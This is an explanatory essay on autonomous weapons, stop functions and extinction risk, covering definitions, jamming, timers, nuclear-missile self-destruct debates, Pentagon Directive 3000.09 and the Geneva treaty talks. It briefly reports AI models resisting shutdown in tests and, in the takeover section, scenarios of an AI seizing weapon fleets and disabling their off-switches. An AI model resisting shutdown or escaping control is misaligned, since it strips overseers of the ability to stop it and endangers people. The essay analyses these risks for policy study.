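# Autonomous weapons, off-switches and human extinction: what the evidence supports

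## The question and the terms it depends on

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Journalists and campaigners often call these "killer robots". Navies have relied for years on a narrow kind, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and several companies now sell armed drones that can find and strike a target by themselves. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade over a treaty to limit autonomous weapons. The latest round of talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

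Most of that argument concerns civilians, the laws of war and who answers for a wrongful killing, but some people fear that these weapons could end humanity. A common objection is that a weapon could do this only if it were unstoppable, had no off-switch and killed every human being, and that no real weapon comes close. Whether the objection works depends a good deal on what "autonomous" and "off-switch" mean, and on how many deaths count as the end of humanity. People on both sides are vague about all three.

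### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomous weapons have no settled definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that "no one can agree" on one. The wording above stays close to that of the US Defense Department. AI and robotics researchers used a different wording in a 2015 open letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. They described autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", and excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones whose operators make every targeting decision. The difference matters for a gun that fires by itself while an officer watches, ready to stop it. The gun is autonomous under the Pentagon's wording because it can attack without the officer doing anything, but it is hard to say whether it is autonomous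 under the letter's.

The remotely piloted drone is at the low end of the scale. Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) explained that some armed drones then in service could take off, land and fly to set points by themselves, but a person still decided whether to fire. The semi-autonomous weapon is next on the scale. Once activated, it attacks only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. With the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, an early example, the crew chose a ship to fire at and the torpedo steered towards the sound.

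*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) gives examples from further up the scale. Dozens of countries protect their warships with close-in guns that are fully autonomous, though only in the restricted setting of the sea. Israel's Harpy, which hunts for radar transmitters, is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target. South Korea briefly placed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun with an optional autonomous mode, on its border with the North. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control.

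The sentry gun is hard to place on a scale of autonomy because its autonomy is a setting. Two identical guns can be set to different levels, and an outsider may be unable to tell which is which. Maas and colleagues had this problem with the war in Ukraine, where they could not establish whether drones capable of full autonomy had ever operated that way.

A weapon can be highly autonomous without being more dangerous to humanity. A ship's anti-missile gun, for example, is highly autonomous but doesn't threaten cities. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sorts autonomous weapons by what they attack: people, crewed vehicles and installations, or other autonomous weapons. The fear of extinction is mostly about weapons that attack people, especially "slaughterbots", small cheap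 drones that each find and kill a person. The name comes from a fictional film that the institute released in 2017.

Another set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. In practice, people may have less control than these terms imply. A person in the loop may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, which makes their approval a weak safeguard. A person on the loop needs a command link, the radio, satellite or cable connection through which an operator controls a weapon. Jamming, or blocking a radio link with interfering signals, can put that person out of the loop in the middle of a battle.

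"Off-switch" and "kill-switch" are popular names for a stop function, which is anything that ends a weapon's ability to attack. A remote command needs a working link, but a timer, a boundary or a self-destruct mechanism can work without one. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* mentions drones that turn off after ten hours or cannot leave a defined area. An enemy who jams the radio therefore blocks remote commands but may not affect the other kinds of stop function.

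### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

People in this debate often conflate three outcomes. One is a global catastrophe, which Maas and colleagues define as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least a million people across several world regions over a period of minutes to several years. They chose that figure from a range left open by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic's influential earlier definition, which held that 10,000 deaths might be too few to qualify and that 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, would be enough.

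A million deaths is roughly one person in eight thousand. Turchin, however, describes a global catastrophe as one that kills all or almost all people. So two authors can agree about everything drones could do and still disagree about whether they pose a "global catastrophic risk".

Extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot recover. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found that few scholars limit the term to extinction. Many also include a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential, and some include suffering on an astronomical scale. A regime that used autonomous weapons to permanently subjugate the world's population would arguably be an existential catastrophe without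 causing extinction, since it would need most of its subjects alive.

Vold and Harris also distinguish direct from indirect extinction, following Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. A direct cause has to be able to reach and kill everyone, as a gamma-ray burst that hit the whole planet would. Nuclear war would more plausibly cause extinction indirectly, without having to reach everyone. Many people would survive the explosions, but over years they might run out of habitable land and essential resources.

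### The objection

Put as strongly as possible, the objection is that extinction by autonomous weapon has three requirements, all of which must hold together:

1. Nobody can stop the weapon by force.
2. Nobody can switch it off.
3. It kills everyone.

The attack must succeed on every count until the end to cause extinction, so the defence needs only one success. If defenders shoot down most of a fleet, or its owner halts it after a week, billions of people may be left. If the fleet beats every defence but never reaches the remote islands, the population left there might recover. The chance of extinction is the chance that force fails to stop the weapon, times the chance that switching it off fails given that force has failed, times the chance that it reaches everyone given both failures. If each chance is 10 percent, the product is one in a thousand.

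The words "given that" matter because the three chances rise together. A fleet big enough to overwhelm every air defence can also reach more people, so multiplying three separate guesses will probably give too small a number. The third requirement is also stricter than the definition of extinction, which allows for a few survivors who cannot recover. The whole list concerns only direct extinction, so even if the objection is sound, it leaves open whether autonomous weapons could start or worsen another disaster that causes extinction.

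The Future of Life Institute argues on its introductory page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, that designers would make these weapons "extremely difficult to simply 'turn off'" so that an enemy could not thwart them, and that humans could therefore plausibly lose control. The headline of *Slaughterbots*, campaign material reposted by the environmental magazine Ecohustler, uses the stronger but still hedged wording "could be impossible". The 2015 letter reprinted beneath that headline does not mention off-switches. The institute's reasoning has a gap, because a design that stops an enemy from turning off a weapon need not stop its owner from doing so. Whether it would in practice is a question for engineers.

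### Order, malfunction and takeover

How much an off-switch helps depends on why the weapon is attacking. In the simplest case, a person ordered the attack, perhaps a head of state in an all-out war, a terrorist, or a hacker who has taken over someone else's fleet. Vold and Harris class such cases as misuse and point out that they are not unique to AI, since people can turn many technologies into weapons. When the owner gives the order, an off-switch is almost no help, because the person holding it wants the attack to continue and everyone else can stop it only by force. When a hacker gives the order, the rightful owner wants to stop the fleet but may no longer be able to. In Turchin's route to extinction, a command accidentally sends a huge stockpile of drones against all humans, and a working off-switch would help enormously.

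Weapons can malfunction without anyone intending harm. Vold and Harris discuss a scenario from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in which armed drones "somehow" learn to operate independently of their controllers and then destroy humanity. They argue that either someone has hacked the drones, which is the previous case, or the drones have malfunctioned. They can see a malfunction leading to extinction only if it sets off runaway self-improvement. Separate faults in single drones would affect only a few at a time. To matter on a global scale, a fault would have to affect a whole drone swarm (many drones that coordinate with one another) or a whole arsenal. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables many units at once, and an error in shared targeting software could similarly misdirect many units. The objection is strongest here, since everybody, including the owner, would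 want the weapons stopped.

The remaining possibility is that another AI system takes control. Turchin reasons that an AI only somewhat more capable than people might have no time to build its own arsenal, and so would use existing robot armies. A standing robot army would also mean that the attacker could be less capable. Turchin illustrates this with a program of a few lines that finds a human, kills the human and repeats. The example omits seizing the fleet and keeping control of it, which is presumably the hard part.

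Vold and Harris have another reason for doubt. They think an AI would need something akin to consciousness or strong intentionality to turn on people deliberately, and that AI is far from having either. The Future of Life Institute has a decent reply on the same introductory page, which is that a heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that it pursues a target, and this is what matters to the person it is chasing. A takeover would require capability and a harmful objective, but not obviously anything more. Even if the weapons had working off-switches, an AI that had captured them would have a reason to disable the switches first.

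### Who holds which view

Few people in this debate predict that autonomous weapons alone will kill everyone. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes a danger to civilians. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* warns that one person could activate hundreds or thousands of slaughterbots, and lists mass destruction, escalation and ethnic cleansing among the results, but not extinction. According to Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell has suggested that one person could kill many thousands. Maas and colleagues judge that swarms could in principle cause mass casualties in cities, but are unlikely to kill even a million people in the near term. Turchin goes furthest, putting the chance of extinction by drone swarm at about 1 percent, under special conditions that include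 cheap drones and a delay in more advanced AI. Turchin also cites Bogosian (2017) for the sceptical view within AI safety that these weapons cannot threaten humanity's existence and distract from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Aguirre has met similar doubts among effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and answers that the weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, could make a great-power war more likely, and offer governments practice for controlling advanced AI. The institute says that its main worry about AI is misaligned intelligence rather than robots.

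### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Engineers can work out from a weapon's design whether its timer still runs when an enemy jams the command link, but not whether an army under pressure will leave the timer switched on. A government's written rules are good evidence of what it has told its forces to do, weaker evidence of what those forces do, and no evidence of what a terrorist group would do. Researchers can study how deployed weapons fail in real conditions. But the fleets so far have been tiny compared with those in extinction scenarios, so the absence of a catastrophe to date is only weak evidence that a fleet thousands of times larger would be safe.

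Experiments on human supervisors test the narrower question of whether a person in or on the loop catches the machine's mistakes. Psychologists can measure that quite well, though usually with volunteers who know that nobody will die. Numerical models like Turchin's and Aguirre's are most useful for ruling out scenarios. If killing everyone took more drones than the world's factories could make, it wouldn't matter much whether anyone wanted to do it. But we couldn't infer from sufficient factory capacity that any government would order the drones.

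That leaves scenario studies and forecasts. A scenario writer can show that a chain of events is coherent, and a forecaster can give it a probability. Turchin does this, but doesn't derive the 1 percent. Vold and Harris point out that human extinction has no precedent, so arguments about it have to be theoretical, and nobody can check a guess about how or when it might happen against experience.

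## How an autonomous weapon can be stopped, and how stopping fails

An autonomous weapon that starts attacking the wrong people will stop eventually. Its operator may command it to stop, its timer may run out, or it may reach the edge of its permitted area or destroy itself. Otherwise, it will run out of power, fuel or ammunition, unless someone shoots it down first. The danger is the harm it can do before then, which Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls the weapon's damage potential. This depends on what the weapon carries, how fast it attacks, how far it can travel, and how long people take to correct the failure.

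As a rough estimate, a fleet that kills *r* people an hour and runs for *t* hours kills *r* × *t* people, or fewer if it runs out of ammunition. Most stop functions shorten *t*.

### Remote commands

Scharre uses an incident over Serbia in April 1999 to show how a person can act as a fail-safe. An American air crew had launched a weapon at the reported position of a radar, and the weapons officer was steering it remotely, using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

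The weapon could be stopped because the link carried a picture back and a command out, the weapon responded, and the person watching wanted it to miss. According to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), a software kill switch would help only if the link still worked and the weapon still responded to commands. People tend to forget the second condition. A hacker who makes a weapon attack its own side will presumably also make it ignore the stop command, and some malfunctions could do the same. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a weapon running on a similar model might not stop even if the command arrived.

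Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it loses its communications link. It can halt, which Scharre calls fail-safe, or keep attacking as a fully autonomous weapon, which he calls fail-deadly. An enemy can disarm a whole fleet of fail-safe weapons by jamming them, so an army that expects heavy jamming has a reason to prefer fail-deadly ones, even though it could not stop them while they were jammed.

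Supervised autonomous weapons have mostly avoided this problem because they sit on crewed ships, bases and vehicles. Their operators are connected to them by wire and can disable a faulty gun by hand. Neither is possible once a weapon has flown away. The operators then depend on software, and a single hack could cause unintended attacks and lock the operators out.

### Timers, boundaries and self-destruction

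A timer can fail because its clock is faulty or because a commander sets it for too long, such as a month. The setting also has to suit the weapon. The ten-hour limit that Turchin mentions would not restrain a small drone that can fly for only ten minutes, though it would matter for one that can land and wait.

A geographic boundary depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. An enemy can corrupt that estimate by sending false data (spoofing), and the weapon may then attack outside its area while its own map shows it inside. Even when the boundary works perfectly, it doesn't protect people inside it.

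Whether a boundary is enough depends heavily on the place. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives two examples in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine that lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. The risk of a mistaken attack was very low, since there were no civilians nearby and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a flying weapon, could travel 70 miles and then search 62 square miles of land for missile launchers. Its tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. ARI's *Hands on the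 Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, argues that militaries are now using modern AI in a wider range of settings than earlier, more bounded systems. If so, boundaries will probably protect people less well than they did for earlier systems like CAPTOR.

Self-destruction is more final than switching off, which leaves an armed drone on the ground that somebody might restart or step on. But a self-destruct charge needs a trigger, usually a timer, a boundary or a remote command, so it has that trigger's weaknesses. The charge can also fail to go off. And if an enemy learns how to trigger it, the owner loses the fleet. Fear of this has shaped the design of nuclear missiles.

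### Running out of energy and ammunition

Turchin says small battery-powered drones can fly for about ten minutes and cover a kilometre or two. When the battery dies, the drone stops working, whatever its software is doing. A sceptical commenter on Aguirre's essay uses this point to argue that people could wait indoors and that an attack by small drones would probably be over in minutes. The commenter guesses that such drones would move at 20 kilometres an hour, and so would need half an hour to spread over a radius of 10 kilometres. With a ten-minute battery, they would come down after about three kilometres.

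I̶t is a good argument about today's small drones, and a weaker one about drones in general.

A carrier vehicle can bring short-range drones close to their targets. Turchin thinks that small drones with engines could have a range of about 1,000 kilometres, and that solar-charged ones might travel 10 kilometres a day. The solar-charged drones would be stationary most of the time and take years to cross a continent, but drones left over from a war could roam for a long time, like moving landmines. Wear on their moving parts would also limit them.

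Ammunition sets a firmer limit on the harm a weapon can do. In Scharre's most extreme case, a faulty weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. A fleet of 100,000 single-use drones that each kill one person can kill at most 100,000 people, even if every off-switch fails. The limit disappears if the weapons can reload and refuel without human help. Until they can, an owner who has lost control of the software can still cut off their supplies.

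### Destruction by force

Force is the only one of these methods that the weapon's enemies can rely on. It works even on a weapon that ignores every command, but the defender needs enough of the right equipment in the right place. Turchin notes that guns have a short range, lasers are expensive and need a clear line of sight, and a swarm can get through nets by attacking repeatedly. Turchin also notes that defensive drones are good at finding attackers, but the defender needs a lot of them. Turchin expects defences to lag behind because people build them in response to weapons that already exist. That seems plausible for the first months of a new kind of attack, but much less certain after several years.

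Jamming can disrupt a swarm's coordination, but a drone that needs no communication link will keep attacking on its own. If the fleet's owner tries to call off the attack, the defender's jammer may block the command.

### Why an owner might not want a switch

Jamming is one of the main reasons to build autonomous weapons. According to Defense One, militaries will try to disrupt each other's communications, and radio works badly in some places anyway, such as under the sea. A weapon that needs no link can keep fighting in those conditions, but while it has no link it cannot receive a stop command, the most familiar off-switch.

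A designer could add a data link used only to stop the weapon. According to Work, a data link could have solved the problem with LOCAAS, but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities. For example, an enemy might seize the link. An intruder who hacks a crewed fighter might ground it, but would struggle to fly it with a pilot in the cockpit. With a remotely piloted drone, Defense One explains, the intruder would have to replicate the controls. With an autonomous weapon, the intruder would only have to change the high-level orders, and the weapon would carry them out.

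A receiver that accepts only "stop" would be much safer than one that also accepts new targets. An enemy who took control of the receiver could disarm the fleet but not turn it on anyone. That failure would be harmless to everyone except the owner, who could lose the war because of it. Armies and bystanders therefore have different incentives when deciding whether to support such a receiver, even if it is easy to build.

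Some weapons also finish their attack too quickly for an off-switch to be practical. Work describes an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. He concludes that requiring the power to deactivate weapons in all instances is "neither realistic nor desirable", partly because commanders might turn to less precise, unguided bombs. This argument is convincing for munitions that last for seconds, but much less so for a weapon that searches for hours, because an operator would have time to act.

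### The missile that cannot be recalled

Nuclear-armed ballistic missiles are the clearest example of an extremely destructive weapon whose owners have chosen not to have a way to stop it. They are not autonomous weapons, though, because people choose their targets.

A missile can be built so that its operators can destroy it in flight. On 1 November 2023 the US Space Force destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific after something went wrong during a test flight, as Space Launch Delta 30's *Minuteman III Test Provides Vital Data Before Termination* reports. The roughly 400 Minuteman IIIs on alert in American silos have no device for destroying them in flight. Allen and Levin (2024) write in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that nobody can recall or deactivate a land-based, sea-based or cruise missile after launch.

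The physicist Sherman Frankel had complained about this more than thirty years earlier. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed to a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that required a country that launched a nuclear weapon by accident to make every effort to destroy it or render it harmless. He searched archives and asked former officials, but found no official study of how to do that for a missile in flight.

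Military leaders had a reason for refusing to put self-destruct mechanisms on missiles. Allen and Levin quote General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, who feared that someone with inside knowledge could use such a mechanism to "dud" the missiles. If the Soviet Union had stolen the codes, it could have destroyed an American retaliatory strike in midair, and the threat of retaliation would have done little to deter an attack.

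A code made of 32 ones and zeros has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy who gets 100 tries has roughly a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing it. Theft is harder to rule out, so Frankel wanted to change the codes regularly, split them and store the parts in separate places. Even so, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told him that "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel responded by proposing a second code to permanently switch off the destruct device once a president had made an irreversible decision to attack. The device could therefore stop a missile that a rogue crew had fired, but by design it would not stop a war that a president had deliberately ordered.

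An intermediate case is a launch that a president orders because of a false alarm. Matthew Costlow, in an exchange published by the Arms Control Association, stresses the Air Force's redundant safeguards, which make it far easier to block a launch than to enable one. But these safeguards act before launch, as do the codes that unlock American warheads, described in War on the Rocks. Von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, objects that Costlow is discussing unauthorised launches, while the danger is an authorised launch made by mistake, with less than ten minutes to decide. Frankel would leave the destruct device active in this case, which would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find the error. Von Hippel would rather get rid of the land-based missiles.

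The extra time might not make the world safer. A president who believed the missiles could be called back might launch them more readily, and Frankel concedes that one could "play chicken", though he thinks this unlikely. The other side would also see the missiles coming, and might fire before the missiles were destroyed. Frankel therefore wanted the target country to be notified at once and able to verify the destruction, which would require a great deal of trust in the middle of a crisis. Retired submarine commanders also objected that the device would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable.

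Allen and Levin argue that secure radio and cryptography have improved enough that the Pentagon should include a device for stopping unauthorised launches in Sentinel, its programme to replace the Minuteman III. They assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, which was a large part of the generals' worry. The case for such a device looks strong to an outsider, yet the United States had gone without one for decades. A military that accepts nuclear missiles without one could easily accept drones without one. But losing a drone fleet to a stolen code would usually matter less than losing a nuclear deterrent, so the objection to a switch is weaker for drones.

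### One fault or 100,000

Suppose an owner tries to stop 100,000 weapons, and each weapon's stop function has a 1 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, such as a loose wire in one drone and a cracked part in another, about 1,000 weapons will keep running. The standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the owner could be confident that the number is between 900 and 1,100.

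Now suppose that the 1 percent is instead the chance of a common-cause failure, such as an error in software that every weapon shares. The whole fleet then stops 99 times in 100, but all 100,000 weapons keep running the other time. The average number that keep running is still 1,000, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe.

Backups help far more against independent failures than against a fault that all the stop functions share. A second, independent stop function that also fails 1 percent of the time would cut the expected number of runaway weapons from 1,000 to 10. If both functions run on the same faulty software, the second adds nothing. It is better to combine stop functions that work in different ways, such as a radio command and a battery that cannot recharge itself.

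Systems that run the same software can all fail at once. Scharre reports that when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down because of a problem that testing had missed. He also cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35 fighter's, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Every copy would have the same errors, though most would presumably be harmless.

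A common-cause failure doesn't necessarily make weapons more dangerous. The one in the F-22s shut systems down. Identical drones share the same flaws, which might make a fleet of them easy to lose control of but also easy for a defender to disable once someone finds the right flaw.

### Whether a missing switch matters

An off-switch helps only if someone uses it in time. If a swarm of single-use drones strikes within ten minutes, and its owner needs fifteen to notice the mistake and agree to stop it, even a perfect switch won't prevent the strike. Supervisors' limited attention makes such delays more likely. Aguirre worries about autonomous weapons that react to one another too fast for humans to intervene, and Scharre, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calls the possible result a "flash war". The term alludes to the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to cut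 the Dow Jones index by nearly 10 percent in minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading automatically, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. But as Scharre notes, nobody can impose a similar halt in a war. Each army would have to build its own circuit breakers, and would worry about being the only one to stop.

An off-switch also doesn't help when the person who holds it ordered the attack. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders to commit a massacre, and a weapon that always obeys removes that obstacle. Aguirre sees a dilemma in giving weapons the ability to refuse, because a weapon that can disobey an illegal order might also disobey a legitimate one, such as an order to stop.

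A catastrophe could therefore happen even if the weapons have off-switches, and a missing switch would not be enough to cause one. Nobody can call back the 40 small munitions once they are seconds from their targets, but they are soon used up. A drone with no receiver, timer or boundary still comes down when its battery dies, and somebody may shoot it down before that. To threaten humanity, a fleet without switches would also need the energy, ammunition and reach to keep killing, and would have to survive everyone trying to destroy it.

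Lacking an off-switch is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. The objection is correct that something must fail to stop the weapons, but the off-switch is not always a separate barrier. In the earlier illustration, force, switches and incomplete reach each had a 10 percent chance of failing to save humanity, so the chance of all three failing was one in a thousand. If the owner ordered the attack and intends to complete it, the switch will almost certainly not help, and the chance rises to about one in a hundred.

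## What written rules require

Governments required stop functions in some weapons long before the debate over autonomous weapons. An early case was the contact mine, which explodes when any ship touches it, whether warship or ferry. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss. The US State Department's Office of the Historian publishes the convention online.

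These weapons must become harmless without a command once they are no longer under control or no longer serve their purpose. Scharre would call that fail-safe. It is a military disadvantage because an enemy can disarm an anchored mine by cutting it loose.

The convention has had less legal force than its wording suggests. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, and it doesn't cover modern influence mines, which go off without contact. The article concludes that the convention still influenced customary law, the rules that states come to treat as binding through practice.

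### A numerical limit for mines

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One of them, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets measurable limits on how long some land mines may stay dangerous. The strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person, when they are scattered by artillery or aircraft. At most 10 percent of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup component that permanently runs out, such as a battery, so that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days.

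Out of 100,000 mines, up to 10,000 could therefore fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and up to 100 could still work after 120 days. If the self-destruct devices fail at the maximum rate of 10%, the backup has to disable 99 of every 100 remaining mines, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This assumes that no common cause makes both mechanisms fail.

These limits would be far too loose for armed drones. They allow all 100,000 mines to stay active until the thirtieth day, which is tolerable only because a mine stays where it lands. Under the same limit, a drone fleet could hunt people for a month before switching itself off.

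The protocol also has large exceptions. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without any self-destruct device if they fence, mark and monitor the area and clear it before they leave. If an enemy attack drives them out, they no longer have to do any of this until they regain control. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralising device only "to the extent feasible". States could delay meeting the standard for older mines for up to nine years. The numbers are requirements for design and construction, so they are not direct evidence of how mines perform in the field.

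### The Pentagon's directive

The most detailed rules for autonomous weapons themselves are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Contrary to a common belief, it does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase appears nowhere in it. A commander could presumably exercise the required judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. Otherwise most of the directive would be pointless, since it sets out how officials approve weapons that attack without further human action.

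The directive also does not clearly require an off-switch that works after launch. The controls must give trained operators "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions", but a procedure that works only before launch might satisfy this requirement. The directive has a separate category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, for weapons whose operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. That category would be redundant if every autonomous weapon had to allow this.

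The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, come closest to requiring a real off-switch. Under the "governable" principle, the department will design AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". However, the principle covers only AI capabilities, and it sets no time limit for deactivation and no minimum reliability.

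The limits on time and area are probably more useful, because they don't depend on a command link. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A jammed weapon can't receive that input, so it must stop when it reaches either limit. Until then it may keep attacking, and the directive sets no maximum for either limit. A month-long attack across a whole province would comply with this rule if the commander intended it, though the laws of war might well forbid it.

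The directive defines failure broadly enough to include jamming, hacking, coding errors and human mistakes. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so it does not aim to eliminate them.

#### Review, exemptions and the waiver

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon at both stages, joined by the research chief at the first and the acquisition chief at the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, that its operators can understand it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

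Several kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against incoming objects in a fast or overwhelming attack
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels in a similar way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

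The exemptions for defensive weapons do not extend to attacks on people. The directive leaves out mines and cyber weapons altogether.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the underlying design rules. A weapon rushed into a war would still be supposed to stay within its limits, but no senior official would have to confirm that it did. The department would be most likely to use the waiver in a great-power war, which is also when it would be most likely to buy autonomous weapons in very large numbers.

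The directive does not limit the number of weapons, which matters a great deal for any extinction scenario. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but not if the fleet grows. Officials could approve a drone on the assumption that the army would buy 500, and the army could later buy 5 million without a second review under this rule. The directive is also internal policy, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress or any other country.

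### What other militaries accept

Other governments have described their positions at the CCW talks in Geneva. Their delegates' statements show what each government is unwilling to sign, but they are weaker evidence than a directive because diplomats are bargaining and need not describe how their armies train.

Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for keeping these weapons within the law. According to the machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate added that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" for themselves and that Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Unlike the American directive, the statement contains no procedure that outsiders could compare with Russia's conduct.

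America's allies also reject a duty of constant supervision. In another machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain's delegate called human control mechanisms "only one facet" of the controls a military may need. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where an incoming threat may leave only seconds to react and nobody could intervene meaningfully.

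The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, agreed with part of this. The ICRC reads the law as requiring people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Control over effects seems a better standard for judging catastrophic risk, because a supervisor who watches a screen without understanding what the fleet will do next does not really control it.

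### The Geneva text

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) met formally for 30 days to try to agree on the contents of a possible instrument. Its *Rolling text*, a draft dated 18 December 2025, would prohibit using these weapons when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures states should take to ensure it.

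One measure is to make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", either feature is enough. A drone with a timer and no radio receiver would comply. So would a drone with a remote off-switch and no timer, even though an enemy could make it impossible to stop by jamming the signal.

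Other measures would limit how long and how widely a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes by itself. The draft would also have states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning as it operates, without a person's involvement. This provision is the most relevant to Hinton's scenario of drones that learn to escape their controllers. Like the off-switch measure, it is worded as something states "should" do.

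Delegates disagreed about how much force that word should have. Bangladesh's delegate complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC's delegate called the measures a minimum, insisted that all of them were required, and pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration. Canada's delegate did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel preferred the order "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control" because some people might take the second phrase to mean continuous human control.

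In a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers' purpose. It would therefore seem to cover a weapon whose autonomy can be switched on or off, such as a sentry gun with an optional autonomous mode, even while an operator approves every shot.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late cuts that included a paragraph partly about manufacturing. The chair dropped it because some delegations would not accept "shall" and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria's delegate regretted the loss, according to another United Nations transcript. The December draft had a provision of this kind, against states making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It was the part of the text that came closest to dealing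 with arsenals, though it would not have capped the number of lawful weapons.

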